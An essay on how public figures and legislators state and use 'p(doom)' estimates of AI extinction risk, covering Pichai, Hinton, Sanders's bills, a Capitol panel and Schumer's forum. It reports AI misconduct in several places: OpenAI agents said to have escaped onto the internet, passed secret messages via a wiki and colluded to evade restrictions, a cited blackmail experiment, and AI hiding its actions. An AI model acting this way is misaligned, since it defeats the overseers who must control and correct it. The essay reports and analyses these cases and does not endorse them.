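If the underlying risk is 50 percent and the response to it removes nine tenths of that risk, p(doom) is 5 percent. Pichai could therefore think the underlying risk is high and still give a low p(doom). A list that translated his "pretty high" into a percentage would record the underlying risk, but Fridman had asked for p(doom).

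Pichai's optimism depends on people seeing the danger in time. Smaller disasters caused by AI might alert them, but AI systems might also hide what they are doing until they can no longer be stopped. People who are confident that humanity will rally may also do less themselves. Fridman added that one should compare the risk with AI to the risk without it, since AI might prevent wars and other catastrophes, and Pichai agreed. On that view, AI with a p(doom) of 5 percent could still make humanity safer overall if it reduced the risk from other dangers by more than 5 percentage points.

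Wikipedia's table correctly lists the 10 percent figure under Fridman, and neither it nor PauseAI's list includes Pichai. But Wikipedia cites the transcript of Fridman's interview with Pichai, so someone checking it in a hurry could easily attribute the figure to Pichai, who is more famous.

Reporters mostly had trouble with the wording. Axios quoted Pichai as optimistic about p(doom), "but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high." The main transcript has no "but" at that point, though the transcript of the episode's opening clip reads "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Read as one sentence, that means nearly the opposite of the shortened quotation. Pichai seems to have broken off one sentence and started another, so Axios probably has the meaning right. He went on to say "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", which makes sense only if he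 had just called the risk high.

Windows Central took the shortened quotation from Axios. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista reported that the 10 percent was Fridman's and that Pichai had not given a figure, although the article's web address includes the claim that Pichai confessed AI will destroy civilization.

### Leaders who give no number

Wikipedia's table lists Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at ">0%". His description of the risk on a podcast in October 2025, "big enough to take seriously", is more informative, because ">0%" could mean a chance of one in a billion. He has not given a percentage since. In September 2026 he told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

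In a heading, eWeek promised p(doom) estimates from leaders "including Musk and Altman", but for Altman it reported his belief that humanity is close to building superintelligence. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and someone who thinks superintelligence will be harmless could make it too.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is also listed at ">0%". His entry comes from a February 2024 podcast, in which he said the risk was "worth researching really carefully". In that remark he recommended studying the risk but didn't estimate its size. Fortune reported that his colleague Lila Ibrahim also avoided giving a percentage. The lists include figures for LeCun and Hinton, although both call such numbers guesses.

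Leaders who refuse to give a number can still take the danger seriously. Altman, Hassabis and Ibrahim all signed a 22-word statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50. Fortune (2023) reported that neither Musk nor anyone from Meta had signed it when it was released. A list of percentages would include Musk but would not show how worried Hassabis is.

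### What "the very makers of AI" believe

In the same June 2025 column, Axios wrote that "the very makers of AI" put the chance that the technology "wipes away our species" at 1 in 10, or maybe 1 in 5. The column gives figures from three people: Musk (20 percent), Amodei (10 to 25 percent) and Fridman (10 percent). Fridman has worked as an AI researcher but is best known for his podcast, and if he is excluded, "the very makers of AI" refers to two company founders, Musk and Amodei.

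The figures also refer to different events, though Axios presented them all as chances of extinction. Fridman had asked about the destruction of civilization, which some people might survive. Amodei's range was for a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and Musk has used his number for several kinds of disaster.

The column also says that Amodei's estimate is "in the same neighborhood" as Musk's, as if each supported the other. But people in this field hear one another's numbers before giving their own. Musk had cited Hinton, Yampolskiy had PauseAI's list in front of him when he posted his figure, and Fridman told Pichai his own estimate before asking for one. An interviewer who wants an independent answer should ask for it before sharing an estimate.

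A year earlier, Fridman had said that most AI engineers he talked to put the chance of AI eventually killing off humans between 1 and 20 percent. These engineers aren't a random sample, but the low end of that range is a tenth of the lowest figure in the Axios summary.

The average of a list can mislead because it leaves out people who declined to give a figure. Suppose three of ten AI company leaders publicly put the risk at 10, 20 and 25 percent, an average of about 18. If the other seven privately think it is 1 percent, the average for all ten is about 6 percent. If they think it is 50 percent, the average is about 40. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the leaders' real average, since a leader might keep quiet because the risk seems tiny or because an honest answer would frighten customers.

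## Bernie Sanders and the use of Hinton's figure in Congress

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has relied mainly on one estimate of AI risk, Hinton's 10 to 20 percent. He included it in a bill in March 2026, and that spring he asked a panel of scientists at the Capitol whether it was exaggerated. He didn't mention on either occasion that Hinton had called it a "wild guess". When he proposed a ban on superintelligence in September, he argued mostly from other evidence.

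| Date (2026) | Occasion | Event | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 25 | Senate speech | People lose control to AI | "A real chance" |
| March 25 | Data center bill | AI wipes people out | 10 to 20% |
| April 30 | Opening remarks at the Capitol | AI wipes people out | 10 to 20% |
| April 30 | Question to the panel | AI wipes out humanity | 10 to 20% |
| September 3 | Announcement of the superintelligence ban | "Potentially cataclysmic results" | None |
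| September 23 | Interview about the ban | AI acts "independently of human control" | "Could" |

Sanders gave no period in any of these statements.

### From a speech to a bill

In his February speech, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Sanders told the Senate that many experts, including Hinton, had warned him of "a real chance" that people could lose control to AI. Most of the speech was about jobs and the wealth of the people investing in AI. After quoting several executives on how much work AI would replace, he said that they were "perhaps" exaggerating or wrong about some detail, but that people should listen to them carefully.

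A month later he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public. The bill opens with a list of what "Congress finds", including that Hinton has stated that he believes there is a "10 to 20 percent chance [for artificial intelligence] to wipe us out." The bill gives no date or source for the remark. The remark is close to what Hinton told Steven Bartlett in a June 2025 interview, where he also said the figure was "just gut".

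If the bill passed, Congress would be finding that Hinton gave this number, which he did, but not that the number is right. The word "believes" is more doubtful, because the range is Hinton's adjusted view, and his own view before the adjustment is above 50 percent.

The drafters left out the words "wild guess" when they cited Hinton's figure, though they were careful about qualifications elsewhere in the findings. They wrote that Demis Hassabis would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, and that Dario Amodei would favor trying to slow down if other countries did the same. They also dated their estimate of Elon Musk's fortune, $826.6 billion, to the day Sanders introduced the bill.

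The findings also quote Musk's remark about "summoning the demon," his prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar work. They leave out the two men's risk percentages, 20 percent for Musk and 25 percent for Amodei. The drafters may have thought Hinton a better source because he has a Nobel Prize and does not run an AI company. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release about the bill from Sanders's office, cites Musk and Amodei for their willingness to slow down.

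Hinton's figure supports only part of the bill. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, a requirement that could reduce the risk of extinction. But those laws would also have to prevent job losses, keep data centers from raising electricity bills and ensure that the centers created union jobs. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 20 percent could still think these other conditions were unrelated to that risk.

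The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. This partly addresses the objection that other countries would continue while the United States stopped, though it wouldn't affect countries that make their own chips.

### The panel at the Capitol

That spring Sanders invited two scientists from North America and two from China to discuss the dangers of AI. In *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, the newsletter Pekingnology published a transcript and dated the event to "Friday (April 30)". April 30 was a Thursday, but the time difference may explain the mismatch. Sanders thanked his Chinese guests for being up at 7 in the morning, and 7 a.m. on Friday in Beijing is 7 p.m. on Thursday in Washington.

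The event was a discussion, as Pekingnology calls it, not a formal hearing. In the transcript, nobody mentions a committee and no other senator speaks. Sanders led the minority on the Senate's health and labor committee as its ranking member, but the chair normally calls a committee's hearings. At a hearing, senators who disagreed with him could have questioned his witnesses and invited their own.

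In his opening remarks, Sanders quoted Hinton as saying that there is a "10 to 20% chance for AI to wipe us out." He then asked whether the rapid, uncontrolled development of AI was a substantial threat to humanity, and whether people like Hinton and the computer scientist Andrew Yao were exaggerating. Yao's claim, that AI poses "existential risks", did not include a number.

| Panelist | Answer | Event | Condition | Figure |
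|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark, MIT | Hinton and others are "sugarcoating it" | The end of "civilization as we know it" | AI is "completely unregulated" | "A lot higher than 20%" |
| Zeng Yi, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | "I should agree" | Catastrophe | Nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe | None |
| David Krueger, University of Montreal | "The risk is higher" | Extinction or something as bad | "If we don't do anything" | Above 50% |
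| Xue Lan, Tsinghua University | Sanders asked him something else | | | None |

Tegmark, a physicist who studies AI, said he based his estimate on a paper his group had recently published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He didn't name it, but he was probably referring to a 2025 study that modeled how often weaker AI systems can keep stronger ones in check in simple games. To get a probability for the end of civilization from that study, he would also have to estimate how often a failure of oversight leads to a disaster, and whether people could recover from it.

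Tegmark's other reason was much like Hinton's. He told the audience to go to the Washington zoo and ask whether the smartest species was in the cages. He later described what appears to be the same blackmail experiment that Hinton had cited in 2025. His answer therefore adds less to Hinton's than a second expert opinion normally would.

Zeng agreed with the warning but gave no probability. He said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, and no practical way to do it, and that people's misunderstanding of current AI could itself lead to catastrophe. Sanders summed this up as a concern that AI "could escape us with calamitous impacts", and Zeng accepted the summary. Zeng also argued that a completely safe AI may be impossible, based on results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of mathematical proof. If he is right, the risk can't be zero,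 but it could still be far below 10 percent.

Krueger, who studies how to make AI systems safe, was the only panelist to explain where Hinton's figure came from. He said Hinton personally believed the risk was more like 50 percent and was "only modulating that down based on the views of other experts". Sanders replied, "That is very comforting," and turned to Xue. Krueger's account matches what Hinton told METR, but he used it to argue that 10 to 20 percent was too low, and he didn't mention that Hinton also called the number a guess.

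Krueger also said that most AI experts who publish in the top venues see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equally bad. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, fewer than half of respondents gave a chance that high when asked about extremely bad outcomes in general. However, the median answer in 2022 was 10 percent when the question was about people losing control of AI.

Sanders asked Xue, who studies science policy, whether countries had cooperated effectively on the threat. Xue said they had not done enough, partly because of "the great uncertainty involved in AI risks". This remark was the closest anyone came to suggesting that the percentages might be unreliable, though Xue didn't mention them.

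The panelists' agreement was predictable. According to Zeng, he, Tegmark and Xue had all supported a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence. Sanders introduced Tegmark as the organizer of the 2023 pause letter and Krueger as the initiator of that year's statement on extinction. Later he jokingly asked Tegmark why Krueger was frightening everyone unnecessarily, and Tegmark said he agreed with Krueger. Nobody like Yann LeCun or Andrew Ng, who could have argued that Hinton was exaggerating, spoke.

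Sanders's question was also a poor way to find out how worried the panelists were. Someone who thinks the risk is 12 percent and someone who thinks it is 90 percent can both answer that Hinton isn't exaggerating. The audience would have learned more if Sanders had asked an open question, such as what the chance of extinction is by 2050.

Hinton's range and Krueger's higher figure can both be right, because Krueger was assuming that nobody acts. Let a be the chance that governments do nothing, p₀ the risk in that case and p₁ the risk if they act. The overall risk is:

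p = a × p₀ + (1 − a) × p₁

Suppose the condition has a 30 percent chance of holding (a), and the risk is 50 percent if it holds (p₀) and 3 percent if it doesn't (p₁). The overall risk is then about 17 percent, which is inside Hinton's range. These inputs are invented, but they show why a legislator should notice the condition before reading "above 50 percent" as a correction of "10 to 20 percent".

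As with Amodei's 25 percent, a legislator also needs to know how far action would reduce the risk. Sanders didn't ask for p₁, and neither Tegmark nor Krueger offered it. But Krueger said that even a 10 percent chance of extinction in the next ten years would be "insane", so he evidently thought the case for acting didn't depend on his own higher estimate.

The panelists also described the current state of research, which is easier to check than their percentages. Krueger had recently asked a workshop of researchers whether any of them thought they had solved how to tell if an AI system would turn against people, and nobody raised a hand. Tegmark had stopped working on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, because he thought people were much closer to building AI they could lose control of than to understanding it. Both statements support Sanders's demand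 for more time better than another guess would, though neither shows how likely a disaster is.

Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) connected the event with his bill to pause data center construction. Sanders himself spoke mainly about cooperation with China that evening. He recalled that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, despite their other differences, had agreed that a nuclear war would be good for neither side.

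### The private briefing in September

On September 16 Sanders brought Hinton to Capitol Hill. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, published beforehand, described a one-hour private briefing for senators of both parties. The other speakers were Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) confirms the briefing took place, in the caption to a photo of Sanders talking to journalists afterward.

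The event was a private briefing, although the Common Dreams article announcing it also called it a "bipartisan hearing". A public hearing would have put Hinton's answers on a record that anyone could quote in full. Without that record, outsiders can't tell whether he gave the senators a percentage or how he qualified it. A week earlier he had told *Newsnight* that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate, so the senators may well have heard a more careful version of the figure than the one in Sanders's bill.

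In its preview, Common Dreams reported that Hinton saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within three decades, the same period given in news reports of his December 2024 radio interview. It also cited Cotra, who had said in 2023 that there was roughly a 50 percent chance of AI making most of the important economic and social decisions by around 2040. Her figure is about who makes decisions, and people might hand those over willingly and survive, but a quick reader could mistake it for a much higher estimate of extinction risk than Hinton's.

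The Next Web noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, whereas the Senate's 2023 AI forums had included technology executives. It described the three speakers as having no direct stake in how Congress wrote the rules. They may have had no financial stake, but Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so he had at least a public position to defend.

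Cotra's part in the briefing was probably the most useful to a legislator. According to The Next Web, outside researchers, not any company's monitoring system, discovered that OpenAI's agents were using a German wiki to pass messages. Congress can respond to a failure like that by requiring better monitoring or faster incident reports, without first agreeing on the chance of extinction.

### The ban on superintelligence

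By then Sanders had announced his next bill, together with Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their press release of September 3, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, contains no risk percentage and doesn't mention Hinton. Instead, it describes how more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had recently found a way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also cites promises that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each made to stop or delay development if they couldn't keep it safe.

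In March, the only estimate of the probability of extinction in Sanders's bill was one scientist's guess. In September, he could point to actual events, which opponents can check without relying on anyone's reputation. These events are still much weaker evidence of extinction risk than of poor security, since there is a large gap between evading a company's restrictions and being able to kill everyone. The release fills part of this gap with possibilities, such as its warning that AI "could be used" to develop bioweapons that kill tens of millions of people.

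The sponsors unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

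The summary contains no probability of disaster, and none of the provisions that journalists quote from the bill depends on one. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill also forbids any system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, such as the ability to deceive humans. As in Coxon's warning, "could" sets no minimum probability, so even a trait with a 1 percent chance of leading to superintelligence fits the definition.

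The sponsors had good reason not to write Hinton's percentage into these rules. An inspector can test whether a model helps design a chemical weapon, but nobody can test whether it adds 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction. At most, the number could help explain why Congress wanted the rules, as it did in the March bill.

When he introduced the ban, Sanders said, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity." This time he left out Hinton's shaky number, which made him sound more certain than Hinton, whose range implies an 80 to 90 percent chance that AI won't wipe people out. Sanders was more careful on a call with reporters, saying that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and that letting companies continue was irresponsible if their own leaders admitted they were losing control.

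Some supporters of the bill went further than Hinton. Fortune quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, as saying that the "most likely outcome" of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". If he had only two outcomes in mind, he put the chance of catastrophe above 50 percent. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

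### Arguments against the policy

Sanders's opponents have mostly disputed his policies rather than Hinton's estimate. After the spring panel, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. He didn't say whether he thought 10 to 20 percent was too high. Someone who accepted the figure could agree with him if they thought American rules would be the safest.

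An editorial headline in *The Washington Post* called Sanders's hopes for cooperation with China a dangerous fantasy, and Fox News reported that he was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials. Pekingnology quotes both, and neither quotation objects to Hinton's figure.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). These benefits would hardly justify a 20 percent chance of extinction, so Castro must think that the chance is much lower or that a ban would do little to reduce it. He conceded only that advanced AI "presents real questions".

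Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable agreement between President Trump and President Xi. Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said whoever won the race for superintelligence would win altogether. Roll Call reports both men's views but quotes neither on the size of the risk.

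In Reason, Del Schlangen objects to the bill's definitions and penalties. Schlangen notes that the sponsors themselves said current models can hack into computers and automate AI research, two capabilities the bill forbids. By that description, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies are already developing. Schlangen also objects to criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. These criticisms would be just as strong if the risk of extinction were 50 percent, because a badly worded law can fail whatever the level of risk.

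Jensen Huang attacked the number itself in a podcast interview that *The New York Times* published on the day Sanders unveiled the bill, but he was answering Ezra Klein, not Sanders.

### Other members of Congress

Ted Cruz, a Republican, has also publicly repeated a percentage, the 10 to 20 percent he heard from Musk, but in the reported exchange he left out Musk's time frame of five to ten years. Sanders cited almost the same range, also without a time frame. Musk took at least part of his estimate from Hinton, so the two senators were relying partly on the same guess.

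Other members warned of the danger without giving a figure. In a statement on the day of the bill's launch, Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards because Americans were "deeply concerned" about AI's potential risks. Casar warned of "potential deadly consequences". He also complained that AI companies were making voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. Even if everyone agreed that the risk was 10 percent, Musk and Casar might disagree about whether that was acceptable, and the figure wouldn't determine who should decide.

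In November Casar turned to a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement (RSI), which he thought some Republicans might support. He posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason doubts that the sponsors have defined the target well enough, since their September bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. But METR estimated the speed of progress over a stated period, so other researchers with access to the data could repeat the measurement, and Congress could write a limit in terms of that speed.

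## Officials who asked for a number or gave their own

In November 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave her own p(doom) as about 15 percent on a podcast. In December Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, asked everyone at a private forum on AI for theirs, which tested how candid they would be. Sanders later cited Hinton's range as a reason to act. No one has shown that any of these numbers has affected a law.

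### A hearing about extinction without percentages

On July 25, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023). Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, told them they had given "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers, "potentially even human extinction". He didn't ask how likely extinction was, and the Press Herald report on the hearing contains no such estimate from the witnesses. Two of them had given journalists estimates that month. Amodei had said there was maybe a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI would go wrong, and Bengio had put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20 percent.

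At the hearing, Bengio said that the right regulation could make a rogue AI less likely by "maybe a factor of 100". He called this his calculation but didn't explain it. Even so, legislators need this kind of estimate, because it concerns how much a law would help. If the reduction applied to his whole 20 percent, the risk would fall to 0.2 percent. But his 20 percent also covered people turning AI against humanity, and he warned the senators that bad actors wouldn't follow the rules. If such people accounted for half of the risk and regulation didn't stop them, the total would fall only to about 10 percent.

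Russell described a safety rule that includes a probability. As he remembered it, regulators once required designers of nuclear plants to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and later changed the limit to once in a million years and then once in 10 million. Once in 10 million years is about 100,000 times less often than the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's 10 percent in a decade, and a core accident is far less serious than extinction. Russell said the nuclear standard came from a real scientific understanding of reactors, while the understanding of AI was in its infancy. No developer could have met a similar standard for AI, so adopting one would have amounted to a ban until the science improved.

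Blumenthal was less careful about dates than his witnesses. He told them he thought they all agreed that superhuman AI was "not decades away" and perhaps only a couple of years off. But Bengio had just testified that it could take a few years or decades, and he repeated this in his reply. Blumenthal had kept only the alarming end of Bengio's range, much as some reporters did with Hinton's forecasts.

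Blumenthal called for action without relying on a percentage, as Darren Jones did in Britain three years later. He said the country needed a regulatory agency that would also pay for research on countermeasures. Josh Hawley, a Republican more worried about the power of large technology companies, asked whether Congress would do anything.

### Schumer's question to 17 participants

Schumer's forum on December 6, 2023, was the eighth of nine private meetings on AI, and its subject was "doomsday scenarios". According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), people in the room said he began by asking participants for their p(doom). Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but wouldn't give his own number. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), citing participants who spoke on the record, reports that Schumer asked all 17 participants for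 both a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for AGI and gave them 30 seconds or less to answer.

One participant told Axios that being asked for a p(doom) was "kind of surreal". The episode is well established, although the question doesn't appear in the prepared remarks that Schumer's office published. In those remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms".

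At 30 seconds each, the answers would have taken at most eight and a half minutes of the hour set aside for risks. Participants could give a number in that time, but could hardly explain which disaster it referred to and by when. The question was also ambiguous because it asked about AGI. A participant who answered zero might have thought that AGI would be safe or that nobody would build it.

| Participant | Written statement | Answer to Schumer |
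|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Extinction is the "most likely outcome" if smarter-than-human AI comes before a solution to alignment | "Somewhere in the double digits" |
| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | Draws partly on his July testimony | Rejected the question |
| Hodan Omaar, ITIF | Policymakers should be clear-eyed about uncertain claims | Similar to other hypothetical, unproven risks |
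| Andrew Ng, AI Fund | Fears of catastrophe are "vastly overhyped" | Not reported |
| Several others, unnamed | | Zero |

Russell told Miller that doom is "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people are deciding what will happen, not predicting it like the weather. This objection is especially strong in the Senate, because the risk depends partly on what laws Congress passes, and anyone who answered Schumer had to guess what he and his colleagues would do. But Russell could still have given separate estimates for a world with strict regulation and a world without it.

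Omaar compared the danger from AI to the fear that a particle accelerator might create a black hole. The comparison shows that a frightening idea can have a negligible probability. But physicists had good evidence against that fear, because cosmic rays have struck Earth for billions of years with more energy than any accelerator can produce. There is no similar record of superhuman AI being harmless.

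### Whether the question tested candor

Russell noticed that the several people who answered zero were "almost perfectly" those with a financial interest in the matter. At least six of the 17 participants ran, worked for or invested in companies that develop AI. Russell concluded that people's interests dictate their beliefs, but their beliefs could also shape their interests, since someone who sees no danger in AI is more likely to invest in it. Russell was surprised that senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk to a discussion about it, but the other participants couldn't have tested those people's claims if they hadn't been there.

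A senator can only catch someone being less than candid by comparing the answer with what that person, or a close colleague, has said elsewhere. Schumer had one good opportunity to do this with Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who attended the forum about two months after Amodei had given a range of 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophe. If Kaplan had answered zero, a senator could have asked why the two founders disagreed so much. Kaplan's answer isn't public. Meeting in private may have made some executives franker, but it also kept outsiders from comparing their answers with the companies' public statements.

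The secrecy also left Schumer to describe the mood of the room. He told reporters that some participants were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected, and the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that the panelists had taken a calmer approach than other experts. The participant who spoke to Axios said that answers varied widely and that some people declined to give one. Both descriptions could be accurate. If ten people had said zero and seven had said 20 percent, the median would have been zero and the average about 8 percent, and a description of the room as generally calm would have omitted that seven of the 17 saw a one in five chance of disaster.

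Russell said people were entitled to be skeptical about the risk if they knew how to control such systems, but that nobody at the forum had raised a hand to say they did. This test is a little too strict, because a person can also be skeptical for other reasons, such as doubting that AGI is possible. It is still better than asking for a p(doom), because other researchers can examine a claim to have solved the problem but not a p(doom) of zero.

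### Arguments in the written statements

Participants could explain their views at greater length in writing. The organizers asked for statements of up to five pages before the event, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). Schumer's office published the statements, but the participants' answers to his question are known only from what people told reporters.

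The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Bourgon runs, studies how to make AI that is smarter than people safe. Its submission, Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023), contains no percentage. It argues that:

1. Developers will probably soon be able to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks.
2. If they do so with anything like today's understanding, people will lose control of it.
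3. If they do so before solving alignment, the most likely outcome is human extinction.

Bourgon cites Hinton twice, both times for his arguments. One is his usual point about intelligence and control, and the other is that even the people who design learning algorithms don't understand how the resulting networks work. Bourgon also says that the AI systems of the time pose no existential threat, and Hubinger said the same of later systems in 2026.

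"Most likely" seems to imply a higher probability than "somewhere in the double digits", which could be as low as 10 percent. But the "most likely" statement assumes that developers go ahead before solving alignment, and Bourgon's answer to Schumer may have allowed for the chance that they don't. If, for example, there were a 40 percent chance that they go ahead too early and a 60 percent chance that everyone then dies, the overall risk would be 24 percent.

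Bourgon told Miller that he didn't find it very useful to settle on an exact number. He considered the risk unacceptably high whether it was a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) or Russian roulette (about 17 percent). He was saying that his policy would be the same anywhere in that range.

His proposals also make sense for people with much lower estimates. He wanted a registry of the owners, locations and uses of advanced AI chips. He also pointed out a possible gap in President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report the results of their safety evaluations but didn't clearly require them to run any. A company could avoid reporting bad results by not testing. A senator who put the risk of extinction at 1 percent, or who cared only about cyberattacks, would have good reason to close that gap.

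He went much further when he asked for an international coalition to ban smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. The size of the risk matters more for that proposal because a ban would also delay the "radically more prosperous future" that Bourgon thinks aligned AI could bring.

Other participants argued that the danger was small without giving a number. In the heading of his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng describes AI as a general-purpose technology with many benefits and "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Omaar observes in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that technological breakthroughs often bring claims that humanity has acquired a power it can't control. Past false alarms are a reason to doubt a new alarm, though people can only look back on the ones that humanity survived.

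### What happened after the forum

Schumer closed the meeting with points he thought everyone could agree on. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he began by saying that AI could bring great benefits but poses immediate and long-term risks if left unchecked.

Mike Rounds, a Republican who hosted the forums with Schumer, told reporters that the group had five or six bills in mind, but he wouldn't name them. Later that month Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer thought drafting comprehensive, bipartisan AI legislation would be "exceedingly ambitious". None of the coverage connects a bill with the answers to Schumer's question. The answers ranged from zero to the double digits and came without definitions, so it is hard to see how a drafter could have used them.

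Another percentage from the same day was easier to turn into policy. After the afternoon forum on national security, Alex Karp, chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Axios that AI should receive one percent of the Pentagon's budget, which Congress could have written into a spending bill. Palantir stood to gain from such spending.

### Lina Khan's 15 percent

Khan appeared on *Hard Fork*, a technology podcast from *The New York Times*, in an episode released on November 10, 2023. The conversation was mainly about how the FTC regulates AI and large technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Personalized GPTs Are Here* (2023). When asked for her p(doom), Khan answered "Maybe, like, 15%" after saying she had to "stay an optimist on this one" and would "hedge on the side of lower risk".

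Taken literally, Khan's answer was a number she had lowered on purpose. Hinton had also lowered his, but he gave his starting point and his reason. Khan's only stated reason was optimism, and she gave no starting point, so a listener can't tell whether she privately thought the risk was 16 percent or 40. In the quoted answer, she also doesn't say what would count as doom or when it might happen.

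Khan's 15 percent is surprisingly high for an optimist. It is three times the 5 percent median from that year's survey of AI researchers, and close to the odds of Russian roulette, which Bourgon called unacceptable a month later. Khan may have been comparing herself with the most worried people in the field. Amodei had mentioned a figure as high as 25 percent by late 2023, and someone who had heard mainly from people like him could easily consider 15 percent hopeful.

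Some coverage treated Khan as another expert. *Silicon Valley's New Metric*, an article on the Latin American startup site Contxto, names her alongside Amodei as one of the "prominent figures" who had commented on p(doom). An online table lists her at about 15 percent and identifies her as a former FTC chair, but leaves out the date and her remark about hedging. Her job gave her some knowledge of how AI companies compete and treat their customers, but no particular insight into whether anyone could control a superhuman AI, so her guess deserves little weight as a forecast.

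An official's opinion can still matter because it might affect policy. The FTC enforces antitrust law to keep companies competing, but many people who worry about extinction think competition makes AI more dangerous. A regulator who agreed with them and put the risk at 15 percent might hesitate to break up a dominant developer, or might allow competitors to agree on a slower pace. One more afraid of a single company controlling the technology would do the opposite. Khan's number is compatible with either policy, and none of the coverage links it to an FTC rule or case.

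## Should such figures carry weight in policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are far too unreliable for governments to use, though they don't object to researchers producing them or companies consulting them. They also conclude that percentages don't even help people express how worried they are. Lina Khan offered her 15 percent as an optimist's estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that they would call someone a techno-optimist only at a figure about a thousand times lower.

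Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, with a theory or with a record of good forecasts on similar questions.
3. Nobody has any of these for human extinction caused by AI.
4. Governments therefore shouldn't restrict AI on the strength of such probabilities.

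Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download. The ban would cause a definite loss to the people and companies who benefit from these models, and the government would have to explain why a speculative danger justified that loss.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise, that governments should not restrict people on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, is demanding. Governments build nuclear deterrents and set interest rates on judgments that many reasonable people reject, and few critics think they should stop until everyone agrees. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a legislator who restricts something owes the public a reason, and that a famous scientist's estimate of 10 percent is a poor one.

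### Past cases and theories

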